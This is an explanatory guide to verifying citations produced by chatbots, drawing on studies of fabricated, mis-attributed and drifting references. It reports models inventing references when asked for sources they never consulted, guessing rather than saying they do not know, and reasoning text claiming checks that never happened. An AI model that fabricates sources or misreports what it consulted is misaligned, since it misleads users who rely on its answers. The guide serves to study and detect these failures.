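# Checking the citations that web-browsing chatbots and reasoning models produce

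## How chatbots come to cite sources, and what can be checked

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in conversation. The widely used ones run on a large language model, which is trained on an enormous body of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. Many chatbots cite sources with numbered links after sentences, a list of papers at the end, or sometimes only a passing mention of an agency. In a journal article, a reference conventionally means that the writer has read the work and found the statement in it. A chatbot's reference looks similar but doesn't guarantee this, because links that look identical can come from different processes, some of which don't involve opening the source.

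The unit of checking is the claim-citation pair, which is one statement together with one source cited for it. A sentence followed by three links therefore makes three pairs, and any of them can be faulty while the others are sound.

### Where a reference comes from

People who build citing systems classify them by where the knowledge comes from. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) separates "parametric" approaches, which rely on what the model stored in its parameters during training, from "non-parametric" ones, which bring in outside documents when answering. Four origins matter to someone reading a finished answer.

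The simplest way for a chatbot to cite a source is from memory. Without a search, the model writes the reference the same way it writes the rest of the sentence, from patterns it learned in training.

In web search mode, a chatbot queries the web while answering, and its references usually come from the search results. Most of these systems retrieve material first and then have the model write from it. In some newer ones, the model itself triggers a search for more evidence partway through writing, which Schreieder and colleagues call "in-generation" attribution.

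A deep research agent works the same way but takes minutes, running many searches, reading pages and writing a long report with citations. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Deep research*, the output also lists the calls the model made, including its searches, the pages it opened and the words it looked up within a page.

Finally, a user may read an answer that has no references and ask where it came from. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, distinguish systems that produce text and citations in one pass from systems that draft first and then add or check citations in a separate step. Asking "what is your source for that?" prompts an informal version of the second approach. The chatbot either searches for a page that agrees with what it has already written or writes a reference from memory. Either way, the source had no part in the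 answer. An inferred reference is one that the model supplies from memory or after answering, rather than from a page it opened for the answer. It may still be a good source for the claim, but the reader can't learn from it how the model arrived at that claim.

### One answer, step by step

OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks ChatGPT for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein on certain immune cells.

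A chatbot that can search the web may answer without doing so. ChatGPT may search automatically, or the user can select search by hand. OpenAI says in its developer guide that a model with the web search tool can choose whether to use it, depending on the prompt, though one older interface always retrieves something first. An answer produced without a search relies on what the model learned in training.

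ChatGPT next typically rewrites the question as a search query, here perhaps "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After looking at the results, it may send a narrower query, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025". Rewriting can drop a condition the user cared about or add one the user never set. The year in this example would steer the search away from older trials. Some products skip the rewriting. In the basic mode that Microsoft describes, the model sends the user's words directly to the search tool and uses the top-ranked sources, without planning multiple steps.

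The search service returns a list of results, which may not include the pages' text. In *Search & Fetch*, the Chinese company DeepSeek sells developers search and page retrieval as separate functions. The search function returns a title, address and summary for each result, with ten results by default, and includes the page's text only if the developer requests it. Fetch retrieves one page. A model that has only the list may cite an article based on its summary, and summaries drop qualifications. The list can also be out of date. OpenAI's search tool has a setting that uses only cached or indexed results, and a cached page may since have changed or been removed. A model can therefore cite a stale link, meaning a link to a page that no longer exists, without having invented it.

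Next, the model may open some of the pages. In OpenAI's tool, only reasoning models (explained below) can open a page or search within it. A model that opens a page may still not get the full text, because a paywall may leave only the abstract visible, and OpenAI limits how much search content is returned during a run unless the developer lifts the limit.

The model then writes its answer, mixing the question, the retrieved text and what it learned in training. A sentence can begin with a figure from an opened page and end with a generalisation from memory. The model can also change a source's "may" to "does", or merge two studies into one.

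The last step is placing the citation. Google publishes a worked example for its Gemini models, about the 2024 European football championship. The response contains the answer's text, a list of web sources, and a table that links stretches of characters to sources in the list. Characters 0 to 85, a sentence naming the winner, the loser and the score, are linked to an Al Jazeera page; the next sentence is linked to that page and one from UEFA. Each link therefore applies to a stretch of text, not to a particular fact, and would look the same if the page gave the winner but not the score. An unsupported citation, a real source that does not back the claim it is attached to, can come from a bad match at this step as easily as from careless writing before it. In Google's example, the title of each source is also only the name of a website. If somebody copies the answer without its links, that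 title becomes a partial reference, a mention that lacks the details needed to find one particular work.

The visible links are also only a selection. OpenAI distinguishes inline citations, which show the most relevant references, from a longer list of every address the model consulted. It warns ChatGPT users that results and citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect" and tells them to open the source.

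### Why a model writes a reference to a work that does not exist

The best-known failure is the fabricated reference, one for which a stated search finds no matching work. It comes from how the model learns, not from any of those steps.

References have a very regular form: surnames, initials, a year, a title in the vocabulary of the field, a journal that publishes such work, a volume and page numbers. A model trained on millions of them learns this form thoroughly. But no pattern predicts which surnames go with which title, so the model has to have stored that particular fact. When it hasn't, the most likely continuation is still something in the form of a reference, with parts that suit the topic.

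On 9 May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. DeepSeek-R1 gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave a third, from MIT in 2007. All three titles sound like machine learning dissertations, but every title and year was wrong.

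The paper turns this intuition into a bound. Take all the plausible statements of some kind and divide them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Now set the model a sorting task on a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and randomly chosen errors, and count a statement as "judged valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting mistakes) − |V|/|E| − δ

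where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with its training text, a quantity that Kalai and colleagues argue is small after the first stage of training. The ratio |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates to one right one; for a reference, with several fields to fill, the wrong combinations are beyond counting. What remains is that a model which cannot tell true from false on some class of facts must produce falsehoods when it generates them. For arbitrary facts the authors recover a rule of thumb: if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Obscure papers, which few other works cite, are probably in much the same position.

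This holds for the model after the first stage of training. Developers then train it further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain to the usual tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, more than "I don't know" does, so a model tuned to score well will guess and give a specific answer.

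Search addresses the cause of the problem, because a model that has retrieved a source's address and title can copy them instead of predicting them. In the Google and OpenAI designs above, the addresses of the formal citations are supplied as structured data alongside the text. But the model can still write a paper's title or a web address from memory in its prose, in the same answer as properly retrieved links. It may also search, find nothing suitable, and still be inclined to give a specific answer. Kalai and colleagues apply their analysis to models with search as well as to those without.

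### Reasoning is not searching

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before its answer. A well-known example is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek (2025) released on 20 January 2025. The steps help with problems that take several stages, but they don't retrieve new documents. R1 was reasoning without searching when it invented a Harvard dissertation.

DeepSeek's products visibly separate web search from reasoning. When DeepSeek (2025) announced its app, five days before R1, it listed "Web search & Deep-Think mode" among the features. For developers, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documents a switch for the written-out reasoning, which is on by default. On 13 November 2026, DeepSeek (2026) offered developers two kinds of search for its V4.1-Flash model. One is web search with citations in non-thinking mode, and the other is "Deep Thinking Search", which searches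 and reads pages throughout the reasoning. Someone who says "I asked DeepSeek" could therefore have used reasoning, search, both or neither.

| | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | References from memory | Search results, then an answer straight away |
| Reasoning on | References from memory, after written-out steps | Searches and page readings between the steps |

Other companies set different limits. OpenAI lets only its reasoning models open pages, and developers using its older GPT-5 cannot run web search at the lowest reasoning setting.

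A model's reasoning text can include a phrase like "checking the 2019 trial" even if the model never checked it. DeepSeek's interface for developers returns the reasoning in one field and the calls to outside tools in another, and only the tool calls show that a search took place.

### Identifiers, indexes and peer review

A full reference to a journal article gives the authors, title, journal, year, volume and pages, and often an identifier, which is a code that points to one publication. The most common identifier is the DOI, or digital object identifier, which consists of "10.", a number for the registrant, a slash, and a string that the registrant chose. Biomedical articles often also have a PMID, their record number in the PubMed database. A link or identifier resolves if it leads to an existing page or record. A made-up DOI usually doesn't resolve, but a made-up PMID tends to open a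 real, unrelated record, because PMIDs are serial numbers and most numbers in the range are taken.

Checkers can do most lookups in four free indexes. PubMed, from the US National Library of Medicine, covers biomedicine and the life sciences. Crossref registers DOIs for publishers and stores the details they deposit. Other agencies also register DOIs, many of them for datasets and preprints, so a DOI missing from Crossref isn't necessarily false. OpenAlex is an open catalogue that combines Crossref's records with other sources across all fields. Google Scholar has the broadest coverage, including theses, books and drafts, but some of its entries come only from other works' reference lists and can include invented works. With an index, a checker can tell a fabricated reference from a metadata error, which is a wrong author, title, journal, year or identifier in a reference to a real work.

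Readers often look to peer review as a mark of quality, since being in an index is not one. In peer review, a journal's editor sends a manuscript to outside specialists, who comment on its methods and reasoning and advise whether to publish it. Publication then means that an editor and usually two or three reviewers found the work acceptable. They have rarely seen the raw data or repeated the analysis, and they cannot vouch for how a chatbot later interprets the paper. Peer-reviewed journals also publish some articles that have not been reviewed. For example, *Citation Accuracy Challenges Posed by Large Language Models* (Zhang and Zhao, 2025), a letter in *JMIR Medical Education*, warns that DeepSeek, ChatGPT and ChatGLM tend to produce correctly formatted but fictional citations. A line at the foot of the letter marks it as a non-peer-reviewed article.

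### Six questions

The work of checking comes down to six questions about each claim-citation pair.

1. Is the reference complete enough to look up?
2. Does the work exist as described?
3. Does the link open?
4. Does the source support the claim?
5. Did the model use the source for the claim? If it did, the citation is faithful.
6. What kind of evidence is the source?

The checks run mostly from least to most effort, with quick lookups first and reading later. A citation that fails one check may still be worth pursuing, because a work behind a dead link may be available elsewhere.

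In an invented example, a chatbot states that coffee after 6 p.m. halves deep sleep, and cites "Hallberg and Osei (2021), Evening caffeine in night-shift nurses, *Journal of Shift Medicine* 14, 201–203", with a link. Crossref lists the article with the same authors, title and pages but dates it 2019, so the reference is to a real work with a metadata error. The link opens, but the article does not support the claim. It reports that nurses who drank coffee in the evening took twelve minutes longer to fall asleep, and Hallberg and Osei never measured deep sleep. The search record lists the article among the results but shows no sign that the model opened it, so the model may have used the summary or only its memory. The article is also a letter to the editor, which the journal published without peer review. A reader who only clicked the link might notice the wrong year but would miss the other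 problems.

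## Recording the answer and completing partial references

The coffee reference could go through all six checks because somebody had saved the sentence, the link and the search record. Often people keep only a paragraph pasted into a document, without its links. Checking therefore starts with saving the answer before clicking on anything.

### What to save

The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), published in 2025, is a reporting guideline for researchers who test chatbots on health questions. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a comparison of five chatbots on vegetarian and vegan diets, recommends following CHART and reporting the model identifiers, the access route, the query settings and the complete outputs. Someone checking a single answer can use the same list, adding the links and the search record.

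| Save | If it is missing |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt and all earlier messages | Nobody can tell whether the user asked for references |
| Product, model version, free or paid access | The result may belong to a model that has since been replaced |
| Date and time | Nobody can match the answer to a version or to the state of the web |
| Search and reasoning settings | A retrieved reference looks the same as a remembered one |
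| Full answer, as text and as a screenshot | Nobody can see which sentence each citation followed |
| The address behind every link | Only a site name or a bare number remains |
| Any list of searches and opened pages | Nobody can check whether the model opened the source |

The prompt often determines whether a chatbot gives any references to check. In *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information*, a study of answers about common cancer operations, Gemini consistently included references, all of them genuine, while ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok gave none. The paper notes that other researchers had obtained references from ChatGPT-3.5 by adding "Cite evidence where appropriate" to the prompt. A finding that ChatGPT gives no sources therefore applies to the particular prompt used.

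*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* found almost the reverse for Gemini. The study put eleven search phrases about a wrist injury to four chatbots. Source links appeared in all eleven of Perplexity's answers, five of Copilot's, one of ChatGPT 5.5's and none of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. The two studies used different questions and testing conditions, so it is impossible to say why Gemini's results differed. Copilot's results also show that a chatbot can link its sources for one question and not for the next, so each answer needs its own record.

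Some of these details are hard to get. In the wrist study, Copilot and Perplexity did not consistently show which model was answering. An accurate record would then say "not shown" and give the date and time. Asking the chatbot isn't a reliable way to find out, because it may answer that question from memory too. The vegetarian-diet study also lists influences that testers cannot fully see, including retrieval functions, the routing of questions between models, and the company's standing instructions.

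Rerunning the prompt later doesn't fill the gaps in a poor record. *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information*, a study of answers about hand, foot and mouth disease, notes that continuous updates to models, retrieval systems and interfaces limit how reproducible results are. A rerun produces a new answer from the model and search results available that day, and answers can differ between sessions even without an update. The old search results, the cached copy of a page and the list of opened pages usually can't be recovered unless someone saved them.

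Researchers also fail to record such details. In *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, Siebielec and Raciborski (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.3, Copilot, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 between 24 and 27 March 2026, without logging in and with default settings. They acknowledge that they did not record browser conditions, whether sessions persisted, or the effects of caching, and that they could not control retrieval, so readers can't be sure which answers involved a web search. Their schedule for the multiple-choice questions also lists Gemini twice and omits ChatGPT, probably by mistake, which leaves the day of ChatGPT's test unclear.

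### Sources too vague to look up

In the same study, besides 90 multiple-choice questions, Siebielec and Raciborski asked each chatbot, in Polish, what sources people should use for information about vaccines. Two reviewers separately rated whether a reader could verify the sources named, choosing "yes", "no" or "partially". Both rated all four chatbots "partially" because the answers named organisations but did not link to them.

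Typical entries were the World Health Organization (WHO), the Polish Ministry of Health and "general practitioner". Copilot and Gemini gave PubMed as a whole, which contains tens of millions of records. DeepSeek gave "peer-reviewed scientific publications in reputable medical journals", which describes a kind of source without naming one. The researchers had hoped for a link to the relevant page, such as a ministry's vaccine page rather than its home page.

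The prompt probably contributed to this, since it asked for a list of at most 200 words in everyday language and did not ask for links. "The WHO" is a reasonable answer to someone who wants to know where to read about vaccines, but it is too vague to support a specific claim, because the WHO publishes thousands of documents and they don't all give the same figures.

As a separate question, the two reviewers assessed whether each chatbot gave the sources for its own answer. Only Copilot did, though the reviewers initially disagreed about this. Its links worked and led to the intended information on government, healthcare provider and health news sites. The other three chatbots gave readers no way to trace their answers, even when they recommended respectable organisations.

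In *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, Tiller, Marcon and colleagues (2026) audited Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025. They asked each chatbot 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They also asked for scientific references, according to *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota. The researchers scored the citations for accuracy and completeness. The median completeness score was 40 percent, and the middle half of the scores ran from 20 to 67 percent.

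*Assessing the Performance of 8 AI Chatbots in Bibliographic Reference Retrieval* (Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista, 2026) checked 400 references on five details: authorship, year, title, source and location. On a scale like that, 40 percent would mean two of the five details. An author and a year can be enough to identify a paper if the surname is rare and the field is small, but "Wang, 2021" is close to useless.

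The 40 percent figure pools all five chatbots, so it can't be used to rank them on references. Tiller and colleagues report that none of the five produced a fully accurate list, because of invented citations and other errors. Completeness and accuracy are separate problems. A fabricated reference often has every field filled in, so scoring on completeness alone would reward a chatbot for inventing references.

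The audit also shows why the record should include the model version. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the publisher's press release, names the products and the month but not the versions. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, lists them: Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok 2. The ChatGPT version dated from November 2022, so it was more than two years old when tested and about three and a half when the news reports appeared. The researchers remark that chatbots do not access real-time data by default, which suggests that they tested without web search. They also wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and acknowledge that this may have overstated how often ordinary users would get problematic answers. The 40 percent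 figure is a reasonable warning about those models without search, but weak evidence about a current chatbot that retrieves pages.

### Asking for the references afterwards

When an answer has no references, or only vague ones, the natural next step is to ask the chatbot for them. Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2*. They took 20 questions about rosacea, a chronic skin disease of the face, from the Q&A site Quora and put each to the three chatbots in a fresh session between 22 and 24 December 2025. They used the free web versions, with web search off and no added reasoning mode.

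The researchers first asked only the question, such as "How do you reduce rosacea flare-ups?", because they reasoned that people rarely ask for sources at the start. After the answer, they sent a second prompt asking for full bibliographic details of "the specific external references used", including authors, year, title and journal, and a link if applicable.

One of the researchers then looked up all 298 references in PubMed and Google Scholar and labeled each one "inaccurate" if its metadata contained an error, "hallucinated" if no publication matched it, and "verifiable" otherwise.

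| Model | References | Answers with specific references | Hallucinated references, by answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 | 6 of 20 | 12.5% in one answer, none in five |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 152 | 20 of 20 | 18.2% to 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 103 | 20 of 20 | 10.0% to 58.3% |

Uçar and colleagues report their results as ranges across answers, without totals for each class and model, so the totals can only be estimated roughly. Claude's 12.5 percent probably means one reference in eight, which would make one invented reference among its 43. If ChatGPT's range covers all 20 answers, it invented between 28 and 76 of its 152 references. The equivalent for DeepSeek is between 11 and 60 of 103. The lower limits would fall if the ranges leave out answers with no invented references, which the wording allows. Either way, the estimates for ChatGPT and DeepSeek overlap too much to show which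 invented more.

These figures are easy to misinterpret. With search off, the models had opened no pages, so they had no "external references used" to report, and the accurate reply to the second prompt was "none". But the prompt assumed that references existed and asked for every field of a formal citation. A model given such a prompt can decline or write references from memory, and any reference it writes this way is inferred, even when the paper it names is genuine.

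Of the three chatbots, Claude came closest to the accurate reply, giving no specific references for 14 of the 20 questions. The share of references that are invented reflects this poorly, because an answer without references adds to neither the numerator nor the denominator. Anyone comparing chatbots also needs the number of answers without references.

The study is still useful because many people ask for sources this way. It shows that the request can add a full, partly fictional bibliography to an answer that had no references. If the sources matter, it is better to turn search on and ask for them in the original question. If the answer already exists, a follow-up can at least allow for a negative reply: "Did you open any pages for this answer? If not, say so." The model may get that wrong too, so any visible list of opened pages is better evidence than its reply.

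### References that change during a conversation

References can also change after the chatbot has given them, which researchers call citation drift. A chatbot usually has no separate, protected list of its references. Earlier messages go back into the model as text, and when the user asks for a shorter version or a different citation style, the model rewrites each reference. It can usually copy them correctly, but it can also drop an author, alter a year or attach a reference to a different sentence.

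Changing the citation style is a particular risk because the new style may require details that the old reference lacked. Suppose the chatbot cited "Hallberg and Osei (2019)" for the invented coffee study, and the user asks for a bibliography with initials and a DOI. If the model has no record to consult, it has to predict both. The new entry then looks more complete than the old one but is less reliable. In very long conversations, the product may also shorten or drop early messages to make room, so the model no longer has the original reference to copy.

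If a user says that a cited paper doesn't exist, the model may offer a replacement, which needs the same checks as the original. Unless the model searched again, the replacement is an inferred reference, even if the original came from a search.

A checker should save the answer after each turn and number the versions. The check should use the version in which the claim first appeared with its citation, and later differences should be treated as separate findings. If only the final bibliography is saved, nobody can tell whether a wrong year came from the search result or from later reformatting.

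### Completing a partial reference

A checker can complete many partial references by hand. Suppose a chatbot states that a lung tumour 4.5 centimetres across is category T2b by size alone, and cites "a cancer staging manual, 8th edition". Staging describes how far a cancer has grown and spread, and the T category describes the main tumour.

The first job is to work out which book this is. Two well-known works fit. One is the *AJCC Cancer Staging Manual* of the American Joint Committee on Cancer, and the other is the *TNM Classification of Malignant Tumours* of the Union for International Cancer Control. Both have an eighth edition dated 2017. The words "staging manual" point to the American book, and a library catalogue supplies its editors and publisher. The table of contents then leads to the chapter on lung cancer:

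> Rami-Porta R, Asamura H, Travis WD, Rusch VW. Lung. In: Amin MB, Edge SB, Greene FL and others, editors. *AJCC Cancer Staging Manual*, 8th edition. Springer, 2017, chapter 36, pages 431–456.

A range of 26 pages is still a lot to search for one number. The checker opens the chapter, finds the table that defines the T categories, and adds its page number to the reference. The page number should come from the book, because a chatbot asked for it may just produce a plausible number between 431 and 456.

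The edition matters here because the staging of lung tumours changed. The eighth edition puts tumours of more than 4 and up to 5 centimetres in T2b, while the seventh put a tumour of 4.5 centimetres in T2a. Someone who checked the claim against the seventh edition would wrongly mark it as unsupported. The two eighth editions use the same size limits for lung tumours, so either can be used to check this claim. The choice between them could matter for breast cancer, because the American manual adds a stage that also takes account of the tumour's grade and receptors.

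The record should keep the chatbot's original words next to the completed reference and note who completed it. Otherwise the chatbot gets credit for a precise citation it never gave. The completed reference is only the checker's best reading of what the chatbot's words refer to, and it can't show that the model drew on the source.

It helps to set a limit before starting the search. For a low-stakes claim, a reasonable limit might be ten minutes, covering two indexes, the named organisation's own site and one general web search for the most distinctive phrase or number. The checker should give up if this produces no candidate, or if it produces several that differ on the claim and nothing in the answer favours one of them. Picking the one that agrees with the chatbot would be finding a new source for the claim, which may be worth doing but is a different task. Some references, such as "peer-reviewed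 scientific publications", are too vague to search for.

### Unverifiable is not false

A checker who abandons a reference at this point records it as unverifiable, along with its original wording, the places searched and the date. The label means that the search did not confirm the reference. The claim may still be true, and someone with a better library or one more detail may find the source.

An unverifiable reference is also different from a fabricated one. To call a reference fabricated, a checker needs enough detail to expect that a search would have found the work if it existed. A title, journal, year and page numbers are usually enough, but "WHO guidance" is too vague for a failed search to show much.

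A chatbot can give an accurate answer even when its references are missing or invented. In the vaccine study, the reviewers judged the chatbots' claims about the advantages and disadvantages of vaccination to be consistent with current science, although only Copilot gave any sources for them. In the rosacea study, a dermatologist who did not know which chatbot had written which answer scored accuracy from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.40 for DeepSeek, 4.35 for ChatGPT and 3.90 for Claude, yet only DeepSeek and ChatGPT readily invented references.

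Any count should record unverifiable references separately. Suppose a chatbot gives ten references, of which five are real, two are fabricated and three are too vague to look up. The fabricated references make up 20 percent of the whole list but 29 percent of those that anyone could check. Counting the vague ones as fabricated would raise the fabricated share of the whole list to 50 percent, while counting them as real would make the list look 80 percent reliable when the checker has confirmed only half of it.

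## Finding out whether the cited work exists and is described correctly

A reference that is complete enough to look up can still be fabricated or contain a metadata error. The lookup needs to distinguish between these, because a wrong year takes a minute to fix, while a claim attributed to a nonexistent paper has no source.

### Looking up one reference

The lookup takes four steps.

1. Resolve the identifier. The DOI Foundation's website accepts any DOI, and PubMed accepts any PMID.
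2. Compare the title on the record with the cited title.
3. If there is no identifier, or it is broken or leads to a different work, search for the title in at least two indexes and then on the open web.
4. Compare the authors, journal and year on the record with those in the reference, reading the whole author list.

The last step is the easiest to skip, but *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026), an audit of reference lists in computing education papers, shows why it matters. One reference in the audit credits a real 2023 conference paper on AI code generation to David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox. The title, conference and DOI are correct, but none of these three prominent researchers in the field wrote the paper.

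The title search needs more than one index because none covers everything. *citecheck* (2026), which describes a program for checking and repairing references, recommends querying several at once for this reason. The checking procedure in *MagTrace* (2026), a project on the literature of magnetism, searches Crossref and then OpenAlex, because Crossref indexes older work poorly. It also records whether the identifier resolves and whether the paper exists as two separate results, because one mistyped digit in a DOI would otherwise make a real paper look fabricated.

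### Starting from the identifier

Large studies automate some of these steps, and their order affects the results. Hell, Vovk and colleagues (July 2026) start from the identifier in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*. For each of eight research projects, they gave three chatbots a short background and goal and asked for up to 50 papers, with title, author, year, journal, DOI and link. The chatbots were the mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all three could search the web.

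The team checked the 641 references that the human expert on each project had not also chosen. They looked up each reference's DOI and compared the Crossref record with the reference. If the DOI failed, they followed the link, and if that also failed, they searched for the title.

| | ChatGPT-4o | ChatGPT Deep Research | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References checked | 196 | 139 | 306 | 641 |
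| All compared fields correct | 46 | 108 | 57 | 211 (33%) |
| Metadata mismatch | 149 | 31 | 228 | 408 (64%) |
| Fabricated | 1 | 0 | 21 | 22 (3%) |

The 3 percent fabrication rate is probably too low. This procedure counts a reference as a metadata mismatch if its DOI leads to a real paper, however little the reference resembles that paper, and nobody searches for the cited title. In 54 cases, the title, first author, year and journal all differed from those of the paper that the DOI or link led to. Some of these references may be to real papers but give the wrong DOI, while others may be fabricated and use the DOI of an unrelated paper. If all 54 were fabricated, the fabrication rate would be 12 percent.

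*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated references from papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and reports that 29 percent used a real identifier, which made them look verifiable.

The physics team also compared only the first author's name, so a reference with the right first author and four invented coauthors would count as fully correct. Their most encouraging result has the same limitation. They repeated one project in July 2026 with ChatGPT Pro 5.5, and all 40 references they checked were correct in every field compared. That is a large improvement on ChatGPT-4o, though it comes from a single project.

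### Starting from the title

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from the title in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, from September 2026. They searched for every title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and scored how closely it matched each result using a standard formula:

similarity = 2M / T

Here M is the number of characters in the stretches of text that appear in both titles in the same order, and T is the total number of characters in both titles. Identical titles score 1, and the researchers treated any score of 0.90 or higher as a possible match.

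In an invented example, a chatbot cites "Evening caffeine and sleep onset in night-shift nurses", but the index contains only "Evening caffeine and sleep onset in day-shift nurses". The titles have 54 and 52 characters and share 49, so the score is (2 × 49)/(54 + 52), or 0.92. A program with a 0.90 cutoff would accept the match, even though the studies are different. To avoid such false matches, Topaz and colleagues reviewed every possible match by hand.

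Each response then went into one of four categories:

- **Verifiable:** the title matches a real paper, and at least one identifier leads to that paper.
- **Partial match:** the title matches a real paper, but no identifier leads to it.
- **Fabricated:** the title matches no paper in the search.
- **Declined:** the model refused to supply a reference.

The category "fabricated" depends only on the title. When the researchers repeated the analysis accepting only PMIDs as identifiers, the verifiable share fell from 30.9 to 18.0 percent, but the fabricated share did not change. Relying on the title avoids the physics study's problem with borrowed identifiers, but a model may reword a real title so heavily that the search misses it, and the reference then counts as fabricated even if its DOI is correct. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) calls this rewording "title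 drift" and lists it among the recurring errors in references that failed a 0.85 cutoff.

The two methods can therefore give the same faulty reference different labels.

| Faulty reference | Identifier first, as in Hell and colleagues | Title first, as in Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Invented title, identifier of an unrelated paper | Metadata mismatch | Fabricated |
| Real title, identifier of an unrelated paper | Metadata mismatch | Partial match |
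| Heavily reworded title, correct identifier | Metadata mismatch | Fabricated |
| Right title, identifier and first author, invented coauthors | Correct | Verifiable, with a wrong author list |

Topaz and colleagues give an example of the second row. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue in cardiovascular disease but the PMID of an orthodontics paper. A checker who trusted the PMID might wrongly replace the title with that of the orthodontics paper, so it is worth looking up both the identifier and the title when the two don't match.

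Both methods can miss some references. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) describes "chimeric" references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One has the correct arXiv number for the well-known paper Self-Refine, but an invented author list and "with GPT-4" added to the title. İlter found nine such references in 50 survey papers, and an automated comparison of authors caught only two. For five of the other seven, the title had changed so much that the search never found the real paper, so the program had no correct author list to compare, and İlter caught them by reading the entries.

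### What 26 models produced without web search

Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models to supply the missing reference's title, authors, journal, year and PMID or DOI. The models came from eight developers and were released between March 2023 and May 2026. The team ran them through the developers' APIs in April and July 2026, without web search. Repeated runs with two versions of the prompt gave 24,518 responses that could be classified.

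Of these responses, 55.4 percent were fabricated, 30.9 percent were verifiable and 12.0 percent were partial matches. The models declined in the remaining 1.7 percent. Only 48.3 percent of the verifiable references had the right journal, year and authors, so 14.9 percent of all responses were correct in every field.

The five models that came out in 2026 did better, fabricating 35.3 percent of their references and getting 31.8 percent correct in every field. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of fully correct references, at 54.6 percent. Fabrication rates ranged from 10.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4 percent for Ministral 3B, a very small model. DeepSeek-R1 fabricated 33.6 percent. Among each developer's models, the smallest one tested gave the fewest verifiable references.

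The task was probably harder than an ordinary request for a source. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference the researchers removed was itself a fabrication that had appeared in print, so a model could succeed only by naming some other, real paper. The models rarely repeated the printed fabrications. The titles they gave had an average similarity of 0.34 to the originals, so they were mostly inventing new references.

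Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated a reference in 10.2 percent of all its responses, compared with 13.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Opus 4.8 declined 52.1 percent of the time and gave a reference in only about 47.9 percent of responses, while Sonnet 4.5 declined less than 3 percent of the time. When they did answer, Opus 4.8 fabricated more often, in 21.3 percent of responses (10.2/47.9), compared with at most about 13.4 percent for Sonnet 4.5.

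The 21.3 percent figure is useful to someone who already has a reference from Opus 4.8 and wonders whether it is real, while the 10.2 percent figure is useful for estimating how many false references will enter a document after a given number of requests.

Whether a model declines to give a reference also depends on the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually gave no specific references in the rosacea study, but it almost always gave one here, where the prompt showed a gap in a published text and asked the model to fill it.

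### The right first author with the wrong coauthors

Among the verifiable references in the biomedical study, 97.1 percent had the right journal and 95.8 percent the right year, but only 51.7 percent had a correct author list. In the incorrect lists, the first author was usually right and the model had invented the others. For example, a model might cite a hypothetical paper by Hallberg, Osei and Lind as "Hallberg, Martin and Chen".

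The way scholars refer to papers probably explains much of this. Other papers cite the work as "Hallberg and colleagues", so the first author's name appears near the topic and year many times in the training text. The coauthors appear mainly in reference lists, which often omit all but the first few names. A model can therefore learn the first author's name well but still guess the others.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same share of verifiable references, at 77.6 and 76.6 percent. Among those references, the author list was correct in 78.7 percent for Opus but 28.7 percent for Sonnet. The scoring rule may explain part of the gap. It accepted shortened lists, so a model that wrote fewer names had fewer chances to make a mistake. "Hallberg et al." would pass, while a full list with one wrong name would fail.

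Smaller models get authors wrong even more often. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine openly available models write 108,000 computer science references without web search. When asked for 15 references at a time, every model got the authors right in fewer than 14 percent of them. Every model produced more references that were entirely correct when asked for five at a time, and the first two references in a list were the most accurate. The citation style made no measurable difference.

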